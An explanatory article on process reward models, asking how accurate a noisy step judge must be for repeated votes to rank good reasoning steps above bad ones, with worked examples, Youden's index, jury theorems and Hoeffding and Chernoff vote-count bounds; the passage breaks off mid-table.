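# When repeated judgements from a noisy process reward model rank good trajectories above bad ones

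## Step judges, repeated votes and the ranking problem

A process reward model is a machine-learning model that judges the individual steps of an AI system's work, such as the lines of a mathematical solution or the clicks of a program that operates a computer. It is one kind of reward model. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists three main uses for reward models: picking the best of several attempts, filtering examples for further training, and supplying the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward.

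Many of these step judges are noisy and may give contradictory verdicts when queried twice about the same step. An obvious remedy is to query the same judge many times and count the favourable verdicts. This only helps if good work receives more of them than bad work, and it isn't obvious how accurate a judge must be for that to happen.

### Trajectories and rewards

Take a small word problem. A baker makes 6 trays of 8 rolls. Three customers buy 5 rolls each, and the baker packs the rest in bags of 3 and sells each bag for 2 euros. How much do the bags bring in? A language model answers in five steps:

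1. 6 × 8 = 48 rolls in all.
2. 3 × 5 = 15 rolls go to the three customers.
3. 48 − 15 = 36 rolls remain.
4. 36 ÷ 3 = 12 bags.
5. 12 × 2 = 24 euros.

Step 3 is wrong. There are 33 rolls left, which makes 11 bags and 22 euros. The whole sequence is a trajectory with T = 5 steps. For an agent, a model that acts in an environment, the steps are actions such as opening a file or picking up an object.

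An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so a trajectory that ends in 24 fails if the correct answer is 22. This reward is easy to compute wherever a program can check the answer, but it doesn't locate the error. It also gives full marks to a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning, which often happens on hard problems. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), mathematicians checked language models' solutions line by line. Among solutions with a correct final answer, they found a flawed step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to problems in the hardest, Olympiad-level set.

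A process reward model scores each step of a response. In the notation of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), an outcome reward model takes a question q and a full response x and returns the probability that the final answer is right, p = ORM(q, x). A process reward model takes only the question, the earlier steps and the current step, and returns pₜ = PRM([q, x₁…xₜ₋₁], xₜ), which is computed without any of the steps after t.

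Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school problems. Final answers were about equally accurate, but among solutions with right answers, models that learned directly from final-answer correctness had a flawed step at least 12.4% of the time, against 3.8% for the best process-based method. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected 800,000 human step labels and found that a judge trained on them picked correct solutions to harder problems much more reliably than one trained on outcomes.

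### Judges that score and judges that write

A scoring judge, called "discriminative" in the literature, is usually a language model with a small classifier in place of its text output. It reads the question and the steps and returns a number for each step, such as 0.31 for step 3. A generative judge writes a critique and then a verdict. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for a four-step geometry solution, in which the critique redoes the arithmetic of the first step, rechecks the second ("Wait a minute, is this accurate?") and puts a boxed "correct" after each.

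A scoring judge, as people normally run it, returns the same score for the same input, so a second query gives 0.31 again and a hundred queries hold no more information than one. A generative judge can give a different verdict each time because it writes its critique one word-piece at a time, and the software draws each piece at random from the probabilities the model assigns. One run on step 3 may redo the subtraction and get 33, while another may check only that subtraction is the right operation and pass the step. The temperature setting controls how far the draws spread; at zero, the software always takes the most likely word-piece, which in principle removes the randomness. In *RLAnything*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) state the limit theorem for such votes; they run their judge at temperature 0.8 and query it three times per step.

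Some judges answer "Yes" or "No" without writing a critique. Software can then read the probability of "Yes" directly, so sampling the answer fifty times would only estimate a number that is already available. When the judge writes a critique first, the overall probability of "Yes" is an average over every critique the model might write. There are too many to list, so the practical approach is to estimate that average by sampling. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) samples N critiques of a step, averages the "Yes" probabilities that follow them, and either uses the average for ranking or thresholds it at 0.5 to get a single label.

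Wang and colleagues instead use only the verdicts, scoring each +1 for good or −1 for bad, and average the scores. Ranking by the share of "good" verdicts gives the same order, since the average is twice that share minus one. The theory assumes that every query returns "good" or "bad", but real judges sometimes return no verdict. Khalifa and colleagues found that untuned models often produced critiques with no usable label, some because the text looped until it hit the length limit.

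### What makes a step good

Step 3 of the baker's calculation is plainly bad. Steps 4 and 5 are harder to classify and so, oddly, is step 1.

A "good" step can mean one that is correct in itself or one that is likely to lead to success. Lightman and colleagues used the first meaning. They asked their labellers whether each step was correct and reasonable, with a neutral label for cases such as a valid but unhelpful suggestion. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) reserve the name "value model" for a judge that uses the second meaning. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that the literature sometimes uses "process reward model" for both kinds of judge.

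The second meaning spread partly because steps can be labelled without human annotators. In *Math-Shepherd* (2023), a model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the share of completions that reach the right answer becomes the step's label. Suppose that all 8 completions succeed from step 2, but only 2 of 8 succeed from the faulty step 3, "48 − 15 = 36", because they correct the result to 33. One labelling rule that Zhang and colleagues tried counts a step as correct if any completion succeeds, so step 3 passes. Zhao and colleagues want a good step to be "both correct and beneficial". They divide the success rate after the step by the rate before it and require a ratio of at least 0.8. Here the ratio is 0.25, so the same step fails.

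An agent's steps may have to be judged by whether the task succeeds. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that the correctness of a single action, unlike that of a line of algebra, is not clear-cut and has to be determined from eventual outcomes. Opening the wrong menu may waste one click or make the whole task fail. Wang and colleagues use outcomes this way in their theorem, where a good step is any step at position i of a trajectory that succeeded, and a bad step is any step at position i of one that failed.

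This choice changes what the ranking claim means. The faulty baker's trajectory and a correct one both open with "6 × 8 = 48". Under the outcome-based meaning, this step is bad in the first trajectory and good in the second, but the judge sees identical text and must pass both at the same rate, so no number of votes will separate them. Under the correct-in-itself meaning, both steps are good and don't need separating. The trajectories diverge at step 3, where there is a difference for a judge to detect under either meaning.

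So a judge's accuracy on step quality is a poor guide to its accuracy on the final outcome, and vice versa. Wang and colleagues measured both before any judge training. On desktop-computer tasks, their judge matched the step-quality labels 86.0% of the time but predicted the final outcome only 55.2% of the time. In a text-based game, a different judge scored 47.0% on step quality and 59.6% on outcome. The step-quality labels were the majority verdict of eight runs of a stronger model, so step-quality accuracy here means agreement with that model. Using the 86.0% figure in a theorem about successful and failed trajectories would give far too optimistic a result.

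Then there are steps 4 and 5. Dividing 36 by 3 does give 12. Zheng and colleagues use a similar case, a calculation that carries x = 2 forward when x should be 3, to explain why they ask only for the earliest error: later steps can follow valid rules and still sit on a wrong path. Four conventions label the baker's trajectory like this:

| Convention | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
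|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step on its own arithmetic | good | good | bad | good | good |
| All steps so far are correct | good | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Labels stop at the first error | good | good | bad | none | none |
| Outcome of the whole trajectory | bad | bad | bad | bad | bad |

Uesato and colleagues use the "so far" convention, Lightman and colleagues stop at the first error, and Wang and colleagues' theorem uses the meaning in the last row.

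The "so far" convention works poorly for models that revise their own work. If step 4 had read "48 − 15 is in fact 33, so 11 bags", the convention would wrongly mark it bad. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore marks a later step bad if it builds on the error and good if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) achieves a similar result by first deleting retracted material and then judging only what remains.

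Yang and colleagues also tested three existing judges on solutions with correct final answers. The best judge accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of those containing a mistake that was later corrected. The weakest accepted 79% and 27%. Part of that drop may come from a different definition of "correct" more than from a lack of skill, since a strict reader would also reject a solution that contains a wrong line.

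### Counting votes on one step

The cleanest test case compares the first error with a correct step in the same place. At step 3, trajectory A has the correct result, 48 − 15 = 33, while trajectory B has 36. A generative judge gives m judgements, or votes, on each of these two steps.

Let p₊ be the probability that one judgement calls a good step good, and p₋ the probability that one judgement calls a bad step bad. Suppose p₊ = 0.8 and p₋ = 0.6. The judge then passes the faulty subtraction 40% of the time. Its discrimination is J = p₊ + p₋ − 1 = 0.4, which is also the gap between the pass rates for good and bad steps, 0.8 − 0.4. Each step has an item-level vote rate, the probability that the judge calls that step good. Here the rates are 0.8 for A's step and 0.4 for B's. With only two steps, p₊ and p₋ determine both vote rates, but they may not determine every step's rate in a large pool.

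With m = 3, suppose A's step gets two good votes and B's gets one. The vote shares are 2/3 and 1/3, and the majority labels are "good" and "bad", so both methods rank A above B. If A's step instead gets three good votes and B's gets two, the shares are 1 and 2/3, which still rank A first, but both majority labels are "good", so the labels tie A and B.

Calculating the probability of each outcome requires the votes to be conditionally independent, meaning that once the step is fixed, one judgement carries no information about the next. If each vote has a 0.4 chance of passing the faulty step, the chance that all three pass it is then 0.4³ = 0.064. If the second and third runs copied the first verdict, the chance would be 0.4, and the extra votes would add no information. Separate runs on the same prompt are conditionally independent because each uses its own random draws.

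Ranking accuracy is the probability that the good item of a good/bad pair gets the higher score. For a single vote on each step, A wins outright when the judge is right about both, with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. For three votes, one adds up, over every possible count k for A's step, the probability of k times the probability that B's step gets fewer than k:

| Score | A higher | Tie | B higher |
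|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 0.480 | 0.440 | 0.080 |
| Three votes each, vote share | 0.749 | 0.187 | 0.065 |
| Three votes each, majority label | 0.581 | 0.383 | 0.037 |

Ties are common when there are few votes, so the way they are counted affects the score. Wang and colleagues use a strict inequality, which counts a tie as a failure. Under this rule the single-vote judge scores 0.48, which looks worse than a coin flip, but it scores 0.70 if ties are broken at random. With three votes, the vote share scores 0.749 under the strict rule and 0.842 with random tie-breaking, while the majority label scores 0.581 and 0.772.

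### Votes on answers are something else

"Majority voting" in this literature usually refers to a different procedure, self-consistency, in which a model solves the same problem many times and the most frequent final answer is chosen without a judge. If five attempts at the baker's problem end in 22, 24, 22, 20 and 22, the answer is 22. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) sampled 40 solutions per question in this way. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual rationale that many sound lines of reasoning lead to the one right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers.

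Voting over judgements samples several judgements of one fixed trajectory. *ScalePRM* (2025) does this with 16 verifications of each solution, and calls the aggregation "self-consistency", a term also used for answer voting. In reinforcement learning, the majority-vote rewards that *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) discusses belong with answer voting, because they reward agreement among a model's own outputs.

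Answer voting fails when the solver's most common answer is wrong, even if a good judge is available. It also can't rank a sound trajectory above a lucky one that ends in the same answer, and it needs answers that a program can match exactly, which a long computer task may not have. Judgement voting has none of these limits, but its rankings depend on how good the judge is.

Studies disagree on whether process reward models pick better answers than majority voting. Lightman and colleagues found selection with their process reward model well ahead of the majority answer. In Zhang and colleagues' first trials, the majority answer among eight attempts averaged 66.2% across seven benchmarks, compared with 65.5% for selection with their best judge. The two methods can also be combined. In *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025)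 use the judge's score to weight each attempt's vote, and find that a low score should often count against the answer.

### The question

Suppose one good item and one bad item each receive m conditionally independent judgements. An item can be a single step, or a whole trajectory once some rule has combined its step votes into one score. For single steps, let Gₘ be the number of "good" votes on the good step and Bₘ the number on the bad step. The ranking problem is to find which values of p₊ and p₋ make the probability that Gₘ > Bₘ approach 1 as m grows, and how large m must be for that probability to exceed a chosen level, such as 95%.

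## The accuracy a judge needs for counting to work

As the number of votes m grows, the probability that repeated votes rank two steps correctly tends to 1 if and only if p₊ + p₋ > 1. Wang and colleagues prove this in the first theorem of *RLAnything* for two steps at the same position, with votes of +1 or −1 and ties counted as failures. The theorem also gives a minimum accuracy for any finite m. Ranking whole trajectories requires a further rule for combining steps.

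### The proof

The proof pairs the j-th vote on the good step with the j-th vote on the bad step and subtracts the second from the first. Call the difference X. The pairing is only bookkeeping, since any other pairing gives the same total. X has three possible values:

- X = 2 if the judge passes the good step and fails the bad one, with probability p₊p₋.
- X = −2 if it fails the good step and passes the bad one, with probability (1 − p₊)(1 − p₋).
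- X = 0 if the two votes agree, with probability p₊(1 − p₋) + (1 − p₊)p₋.

The mean of X is therefore 2p₊p₋ − 2(1 − p₊)(1 − p₋). The p₊p₋ terms cancel when we expand this, so the mean is 2(p₊ + p₋ − 1), or 2J. For the judge with p₊ = 0.8 and p₋ = 0.6, the mean is 0.8.

The rest follows from the law of large numbers: the average of many independent draws from one distribution approaches that distribution's mean. The gap between the two steps' scores is the average of X over m pairs, so it approaches 2J as m grows. If J is positive, the probability of a gap of zero or less tends to 0, and ranking accuracy tends to 1. If J is negative, the bad step ends up ahead and ranking accuracy tends to 0. Wang and colleagues use the strong form of the law, under which the gap eventually has the right sign and keeps it, but the weak form is enough for a statement about probabilities.

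If J is zero, then p₋ = 1 − p₊, and X is 2 or −2 with probability p₊(1 − p₊) each. The two steps are then equally likely to win for any m, and otherwise they tie. With p₊ = 0.8 and p₋ = 0.2, one vote each gives the good step a 16% chance of winning and a 68% chance of a tie. With 100 votes each, the chance of a tie falls to about 7% and the good step's chance of winning rises to about 46.5%, approaching one half as m grows.

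Wang and colleagues give one half as the limit for every judge with p₊ + p₋ = 1, but there are two exceptions. A judge that always says "good" has p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0, and a judge that always says "bad" has p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1. Their votes never vary, so every comparison is a tie and strict ranking accuracy is 0 for every m. The theorem still holds, because it only requires that accuracy not tend to 1 in these cases.

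The proof needs all 2m votes to be conditionally independent. It also needs p₊ and p₋ to be the judge's rates on those two steps, not averages over a large pool.

### One rate can be poor

Written as p₊ > 1 − p₋, the condition means that the judge must pass good steps more often than bad ones. Either p₊ or p₋ can be below one half if the other is high enough, but they can't both be. A judge that passes 90% of good steps and 70% of bad ones has the same J, 0.2, as one that passes 40% and 20%. General leniency or severity shifts both scores by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

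Statisticians call J Youden's index, after W. J. Youden, who proposed it in 1950 to summarize how well a diagnostic test works. For a medical test, it is sensitivity (the share of sick patients the test detects) plus specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) minus 1. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing language-model judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the two rates and equals (J + 1)/2. The theorem's condition is equivalent to a balanced accuracy above one half.

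A judge's balanced accuracy equals its ranking accuracy with one vote per step and ties broken at random. The probabilities of X = 2 and X = −2 differ by J, and all three probabilities add up to 1, so the probability of a win plus half the probability of a tie is (1 + J)/2, which is the balanced accuracy. This gives the earlier figure of 0.70 for the 0.8 and 0.6 judge.

With unlimited votes, ranking depends only on the sign of J, but other uses of a judge depend on the size of J. Collot and colleagues show that the difference a judge measures between two models' rates of good outputs is J times the true difference. To recover a model's true rate, one subtracts the rate at which the judge passes bad outputs from the measured pass rate, then divides by J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when J is small. With J = 0.2, an error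 of 2 points in the measured pass rate becomes an error of 10 points in the estimate.

The same threshold appears in reinforcement learning. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model training on a noisy pass/fail reward and find that the share of bad solutions shrinks when J is above zero, stays constant at zero and grows below it. They also trained a small language model to write Python programs, using rewards corrupted by varying amounts. Its accuracy on separate test problems rose when J was above zero and fell when J was below zero.

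### Condorcet's jury

The best-known theorem about counting votes has a different threshold. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group that decides a two-way question by majority. If the members vote independently and each is right with the same probability p > ½, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its probability of being right tends to 1 as it grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sketches a proof of the limit that again uses the law of large numbers. The share of correct votes approaches p, which is above one half.

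Condorcet's jury needs accuracy above one half because it has one defendant and must compare its vote count with a fixed mark. The ranking problem doesn't have this requirement because it is like a jury with two defendants, one guilty and one innocent, where all that matters is who receives more votes to convict. A jury that votes to convict nearly everyone can still rank the two correctly, provided it votes to convict the guilty one a little more often.

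A single p also can't describe a judge whose accuracy differs between good and bad steps. Dietrich and Spiekermann note in *Jury Theorems* that guilt may be easier to recognise than innocence, or the reverse. The version of the theorem that allows for this requires a juror to be right more than half the time both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. For a step judge, that means p₊ > ½ and p₋ > ½, which is stricter than p₊ + p₋ > 1.

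Guarantees for repeated judging often assume this stricter condition. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Rautenberg and Schippkus, 2026) shows that when a majority of repeated judge calls decides whether to keep an answer, the chance of passing a wrong answer falls exponentially with the number of calls. The result assumes that the judge passes right answers more than half the time and wrong answers less than half the time. The experiments match the theory closely, but they use an artificial judge that flips the assigned label with probability 0.25. This judge is therefore correct about 75% of the time on both right and wrong answers, and its errors are independent by construction.

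When a judge's probability p of being right is below one half, a majority vote is less accurate than a single call. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) measured this directly by having a model judge nine times whether an agent's coding work met each of a list of yes/no criteria. On 19.8% of the criteria, the judge was wrong in most of its runs. For these criteria, single calls were right 10.5% of the time, majorities of three 6.5% and majorities of nine never. The majorities of nine were bound to be wrong because the same nine runs were used to select the criteria, but the drop from single calls to majorities of three is what Condorcet's theorem predicts for p < ½.

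*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives both thresholds. The critical value for majority voting is one half. For a verifier that accepts or rejects candidates, it is the point where the verifier accepts right and wrong candidates equally often, which is again J = 0. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by p₊/(1 − p₋). With p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.3, the factor is only about 1.29, but ten independent acceptances multiply the odds by about 12. So the votes of a judge that passes most bad steps can still carry information, but the way they are counted determines whether that information is kept.

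### Vote shares and majority labels

Take that judge, with p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.3, and rank the two steps in two ways. The vote shares tend to 0.9 for the good step and 0.7 for the bad one, which is the right order. Both shares are above one half, however, so both majority labels become "good" and the steps tie. The strict ranking accuracies move in opposite directions as votes accumulate:

| Votes per step | Vote share | Majority label |
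|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| 9 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

With a single vote, the two rules are identical. With more votes, the majority label becomes increasingly likely to be wrong for the bad step. Breaking ties at random would bring the majority label's accuracy back to about one half, which is no better than ignoring the judge.

The opposite case is a severe judge with p₊ = 0.4 and p₋ = 0.7. The share of "good" votes tends to 0.4 for good work and 0.3 for bad work, again in the right order, but both majority labels become "bad". A judge that rejects most good work can therefore still rank it above bad work, as long as the ranking uses the share of votes rather than the majority label.

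One can draw every possible judge as a point in a square, with p₊ along one side and p₋ along the other. The two rules behave as follows with many votes, taking m to be odd so that each step has a clear majority:

| Region | Example (p₊, p₋) | Vote shares | Majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rates above ½ | 0.8, 0.6 | right order | right order |
| p₊ above ½, p₋ below ½, sum above 1 | 0.9, 0.3 | right order | tie, both "good" |
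| p₊ below ½, p₋ above ½, sum above 1 | 0.4, 0.7 | right order | tie, both "bad" |
| p₊ above ½, p₋ below ½, sum below 1 | 0.6, 0.2 | wrong order | tie, both "good" |
| p₊ below ½, p₋ above ½, sum below 1 | 0.2, 0.7 | wrong order | tie, both "bad" |
| Both rates below ½ | 0.3, 0.4 | wrong order | wrong order |
| Sum exactly 1, votes random | 0.7, 0.3 | right half the time | tie, except at ½, ½ |
| Sum exactly 1, votes fixed | 1, 0 | tie | tie |

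If a rate is exactly one half, the majority label for that kind of step is a coin flip no matter how many votes there are. At the centre of the square, both rates are one half, so the good step wins a quarter of the time, loses a quarter of the time and ties half the time.

Vote shares work in half of the square and majority labels in a quarter of it. Majority labels do better only in the two regions where they tie and the sum is below 1. Vote shares give the wrong order there every time in the limit, so breaking the tie at random is an improvement. But a user who suspects that a judge is in one of those regions has little reason to consult it, except perhaps to reverse its votes.

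Any cut-off between the two pass rates separates good steps from bad ones. The judge that is right on 0.9 of good steps and 0.3 of bad ones passes them at rates of 0.9 and 0.7, so a cut-off of 0.8 would work where a simple majority fails. Choosing that cut-off requires knowing roughly where the two rates lie, whereas comparing vote shares requires no cut-off. Wang and colleagues include the vote share in their training reward but use majority labels as their reference for step quality. Those labels are trustworthy only where the stronger model that supplied them is right more than half the time on both good and bad steps.

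### Where real judges fall

Many measured judges are lenient, with p₊ high and p₋ low. *PRMBench* (2025) includes two step judges that are right on over 95% of correct steps but on only 17% of incorrect ones on average, for a J of about 0.12. Such judges can be improved. The step judge in *MedPRMBench* (2026), which was trained for medical reasoning, accepts 95.2% of correct steps and detects 75.7% of wrong ones, so its J is about 0.71 and it would satisfy either rule. These rates are averages over many steps, so they apply to repeated votes on one step only if the judge's rate on that step is close to the average.

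Part of the leniency may come from the training data. A solution that ends in failure often has several correct steps before its first error. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that steps labelled correct can therefore outnumber those labelled incorrect even within failed solutions, and that judges trained on such data tend to reward steps that merely sound plausible.

Judges of whole computer tasks also tend to accept failures. In *OSReward* (2026), a large group of judges accepts nearly everything, including failures, while a smaller group catches more failures but rejects some successes. About two-thirds of all errors are unfinished tasks accepted as complete, and this is the most common error for every judge tested.

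Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested majority voting with lenient judges in *Beyond Consensus*. They asked 14 language models to check model-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs, and compared the verdicts with those of human experts. Most of the judges recognised over 96% of valid feedback but typically less than 25% of invalid feedback. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid items. Rejecting an item when at least four judges objected raised this to 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of the valid ones. Each vote came from a different model, so this isn't a test of repeated sampling. It does show that requiring a majority to object can miss invalid items that a lower threshold would catch. Finding a better threshold may require human labels, which Jain and colleagues used to find theirs.

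### High accuracy with little discrimination

Overall accuracy can hide leniency. Only about 7.5% of the feedback items that the experts checked were invalid, so a judge that labels every item good would be right about 92.5% of the time. The table compares this hypothetical judge with one at the edge of the typical range that Jain and colleagues report and with Gemini 2.5-Pro, which had the highest detection rate for invalid feedback. The accuracies are calculated from the two rates and the 7.5% figure.

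| Judge | p₊ | p₋ | J | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "good" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 92.5% |
| Typical lenient judge | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5-Pro | 0.838 | 0.535 | 0.37 | 81.5% |

Among the three judges, the higher the overall accuracy, the worse the judge is for ranking. The most accurate one can't separate any pair of items, no matter how many votes are counted, and the least accurate is the only one whose rates are both above one half.

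Collot and colleagues found the same reversal in practice. On a set of 1,000 labelled outputs, 8.3% of which broke a safety rule, one judge had an accuracy of 90% and a J of 0.49, while another had an accuracy of 85% and a J of 0.61. They also simulated 100,000 choices of which of three judges would best rank a set of models by how often the models broke the rules. They picked the best judge 75.2% of the time using balanced accuracy and 67.5% of the time using plain accuracy. Balanced accuracy was the best of the four measures they tried, and its misses were partly due to estimating it from a limited set of labels.

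Counting can work even when a judge's overall accuracy is below 50%. Wang and colleagues' text-game judge had a step-quality accuracy of 47.0%. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the steps were good. Rates of p₊ = 0.4 and p₋ = 0.75 would then give 47% accuracy and a J of 0.15, so counting would work. Rates of p₊ = 0.5 and p₋ = 0.35 would give the same accuracy but a J of −0.15, so counting would fail. The overall accuracies reported for the judges in *RLAnything* therefore don't determine p₊ + p₋, the quantity in the theorem.

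### Judges whose votes point the wrong way

A negative J can arise naturally when "good" means "from a successful trajectory". In Wang and colleagues' scheme, a vote of −1 can mean that a step made no progress towards the goal. Suppose an agent succeeds more often when it re-reads a file before editing it, but the judge marks re-reading as no progress. The judge would then fail steps from successful trajectories more often than steps from failed ones, and adding votes would make the wrong ranking more certain.

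In principle, reversing every vote is a simple remedy for a judge with negative J, because it turns p₊ into 1 − p₊ and p₋ into 1 − p₋, which changes J to −J. A judge with rates of 0.3 and 0.4 becomes one with 0.7 and 0.6, so both vote shares and majority labels rank correctly. A judge with 0.6 and 0.2 becomes one with 0.4 and 0.8, so vote shares rank correctly, but the majority labels are still tied, now at "bad" instead of "good". Aksu proves that reversal restores the value of a misleading verifier. Dietrich and Spiekermann use a similar idea to argue that systematic incompetence is unstable, because voters who learn that they are usually wrong can do the opposite.

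The sign of J is hard to learn. Suppose one step gets 60% "good" votes and another gets 30%. A judge with p₊ = 0.6 and p₋ = 0.7 produces these shares if the first step is the good one. A judge with p₊ = 0.3 and p₋ = 0.4 produces the same shares if the second step is the good one. Collecting more votes on these two steps wouldn't distinguish the two cases, so the sign of J has to come from other information, usually a set of labelled steps with enough bad ones to estimate p₋. Even then, the sign may differ between kinds of step, in which case reversing all the votes would correct some rankings and make others wrong.

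## How many judgements are enough

A positive J guarantees the right order only as the number of votes grows without bound. With a fixed number of votes, the good step can still tie or lose, and the chance of this depends on the size of J. The number of votes needed is roughly proportional to 1/J², so halving J quadruples it. For two judges with J = 0.2 and a failure rate of 5%, the exact numbers are 38 and 25 votes per step, while the bound in Wang and colleagues' theorem gives 300 for both.

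All the calculations below rest on the same assumptions as the limit theorem, including conditionally independent votes.

### Hoeffding's inequality

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent random quantities is likely to stray from its mean, provided that each quantity has a known minimum and maximum. In the form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives, S is the sum of X₁, …, Xₙ, each Xᵢ lies between aᵢ and bᵢ, and for any t > 0

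P(S − E[S] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²).

So the chance of exceeding the mean by t or more falls exponentially with t², but more slowly if the individual quantities have wide ranges. The same bound applies to falling short of the mean by t or more, since one can reverse the sign of every Xᵢ.

We can apply this to two steps by scoring each vote +1 or −1 and taking the m paired differences from the proof of the limit theorem. Their sum has mean 2mJ. The good step fails to win when the sum is zero or less, which is at least 2mJ below the mean. Each difference lies between −2 and 2, a range of 4, so the squared ranges add up to 16m. The chance of a tie or a wrong order is therefore at most exp(−2(2mJ)²/(16m)) = exp(−mJ²/2).

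Treating the votes separately gives a tighter bound. The same sum contains 2m independent votes, each with a range of 2, so the squared ranges add up to only 8m and the bound becomes exp(−mJ²). Pairing the votes loosens the bound because the inequality has to allow for the largest variance possible within the range. That variance is 4 for a quantity between −2 and 2, but the difference between two independent ±1 votes has a variance of at most 2.

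The second bound keeps the chance of failure at or below δ once m reaches ln(1/δ)/J². With δ = 0.05, a judge with J = 0.2 needs 75 votes per step, compared with 150 under the paired version. The second bound requires 300 votes at J = 0.1 and 9 at J = 0.6. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 at J = 0.2 raises the number from 75 to 116, a much smaller increase than halving J causes.

Wang and colleagues also apply Hoeffding's inequality to paired differences, but their exponent is mJ²/4, half of what the inequality allows. Leaving out the 2 in front of t² would produce this exponent. Their bound is still true, but it is weaker than the correct one and raises the number of votes the paired version requires from 150 to 300. With the three votes per step used in their experiments, the highest ranking accuracy it guarantees is 53%, even for a perfect judge.

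### The Chernoff bound

A balanced judge with p₊ = p₋ = 0.6 and a lenient judge with p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.3 both have J = 0.2. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same number of votes for both because it uses only the means and the endpoints of the ranges (abstract of Hoeffding, *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables*, 1963, reprinted 1994). A Chernoff bound uses the full distribution of each vote, so it can give different numbers for the two judges.

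Draw one vote on each step. Let w = p₊p₋ be the probability that the good step gains a vote on the bad one, and u = (1 − p₊)(1 − p₋) the probability that it loses one. Otherwise the lead stays the same. The derivation then has three steps:

1. Let L be the good step's lead after m pairs and s any positive number. Whenever L is zero or negative, e^(−sL) is at least 1, so the probability of a tie or a wrong order can't exceed the mean of e^(−sL).
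2. The pairs are independent, so this mean is a product of m identical factors: (we^(−s) + ue^s + 1 − w − u)^m.
3. The bound holds for every positive s, so one picks the s that makes it smallest. When both w and u are positive, this is the s for which e^s = √(w/u), and the bound becomes (1 − (√w − √u)²)^m.

Written in terms of the judge's two rates, this is

P(tie or wrong order) ≤ [√(p₊(1 − p₋)) + √(p₋(1 − p₊))]^(2m).

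For the balanced judge, the square of the bracket is 0.96, and 0.96^m falls below 0.05 at m = 74. For the lenient judge, the square is about 0.935, and m = 45 is enough. When the two rates are equal, the square is exactly 1 − J², which is very close to exp(−J²) for small J, so the Chernoff bound lowers the required number of votes by only one for the balanced judge.

Recent papers give similar bounds for answer voting. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a model gives the correct answer with probability p₁ and a particular wrong answer with probability p₂, the chance that the wrong answer gets at least as many votes as the correct one in N samples is at most exp(−N(√p₁ − √p₂)²). The square roots arise in the same way as above. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) derives a bound from the margin p₁ − p₂ and the number of possible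 answers. For a two-answer question with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and a 5% failure target, the first bound gives 149 samples and the second 373. Both bounds are correct, but planning with the looser one would more than double the number of samples.

### Why equal J doesn't mean equal cost

The normal approximation shows most clearly why the lenient judge needs fewer votes. By the central limit theorem, the good step's lead after many votes roughly follows a bell curve. Its mean is mJ and its variance is mV, where V = p₊(1 − p₊) + p₋(1 − p₋). On a bell curve, 5% of the probability lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so the lead is positive about 95% of the time when

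m ≈ 1.645² × V / J².

V is 0.48 for the balanced judge and 0.30 for the lenient one, so they need about 33 and 21 votes respectively. The average gap between votes on good and bad steps is the same for both judges, but the balanced judge's votes are noisier. A yes/no vote varies most when the two outcomes are equally likely, and hardly at all when one is nearly certain. The lenient judge passes good steps 90% of the time, so its scores for good steps have little noise.

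In the extreme case with the same J, p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0.2. This judge never rejects a good step, so a single "bad" vote identifies the bad one. The ranking fails when the judge passes the bad step in all m votes, which has probability 0.8^m and falls below 5% at 14 votes. The Chernoff bound is also 0.8^m, so it is exact here.

For other judges, an exact calculation uses the same sum as the earlier three-vote example. The vote counts Gₘ and Bₘ follow binomial distributions with rates p₊ and 1 − p₋, so

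P(Gₘ > Bₘ) = Σ P(Gₘ = k) × P(Bₘ < k), for k from 1 to m.

A computer can evaluate this instantly for any realistic m, so there is little reason to use a bound when the two rates are known. The table compares how many votes per step each method gives for a 5% failure target.

| Method | Balanced judge (0.6, 0.6) | Lenient judge (0.9, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
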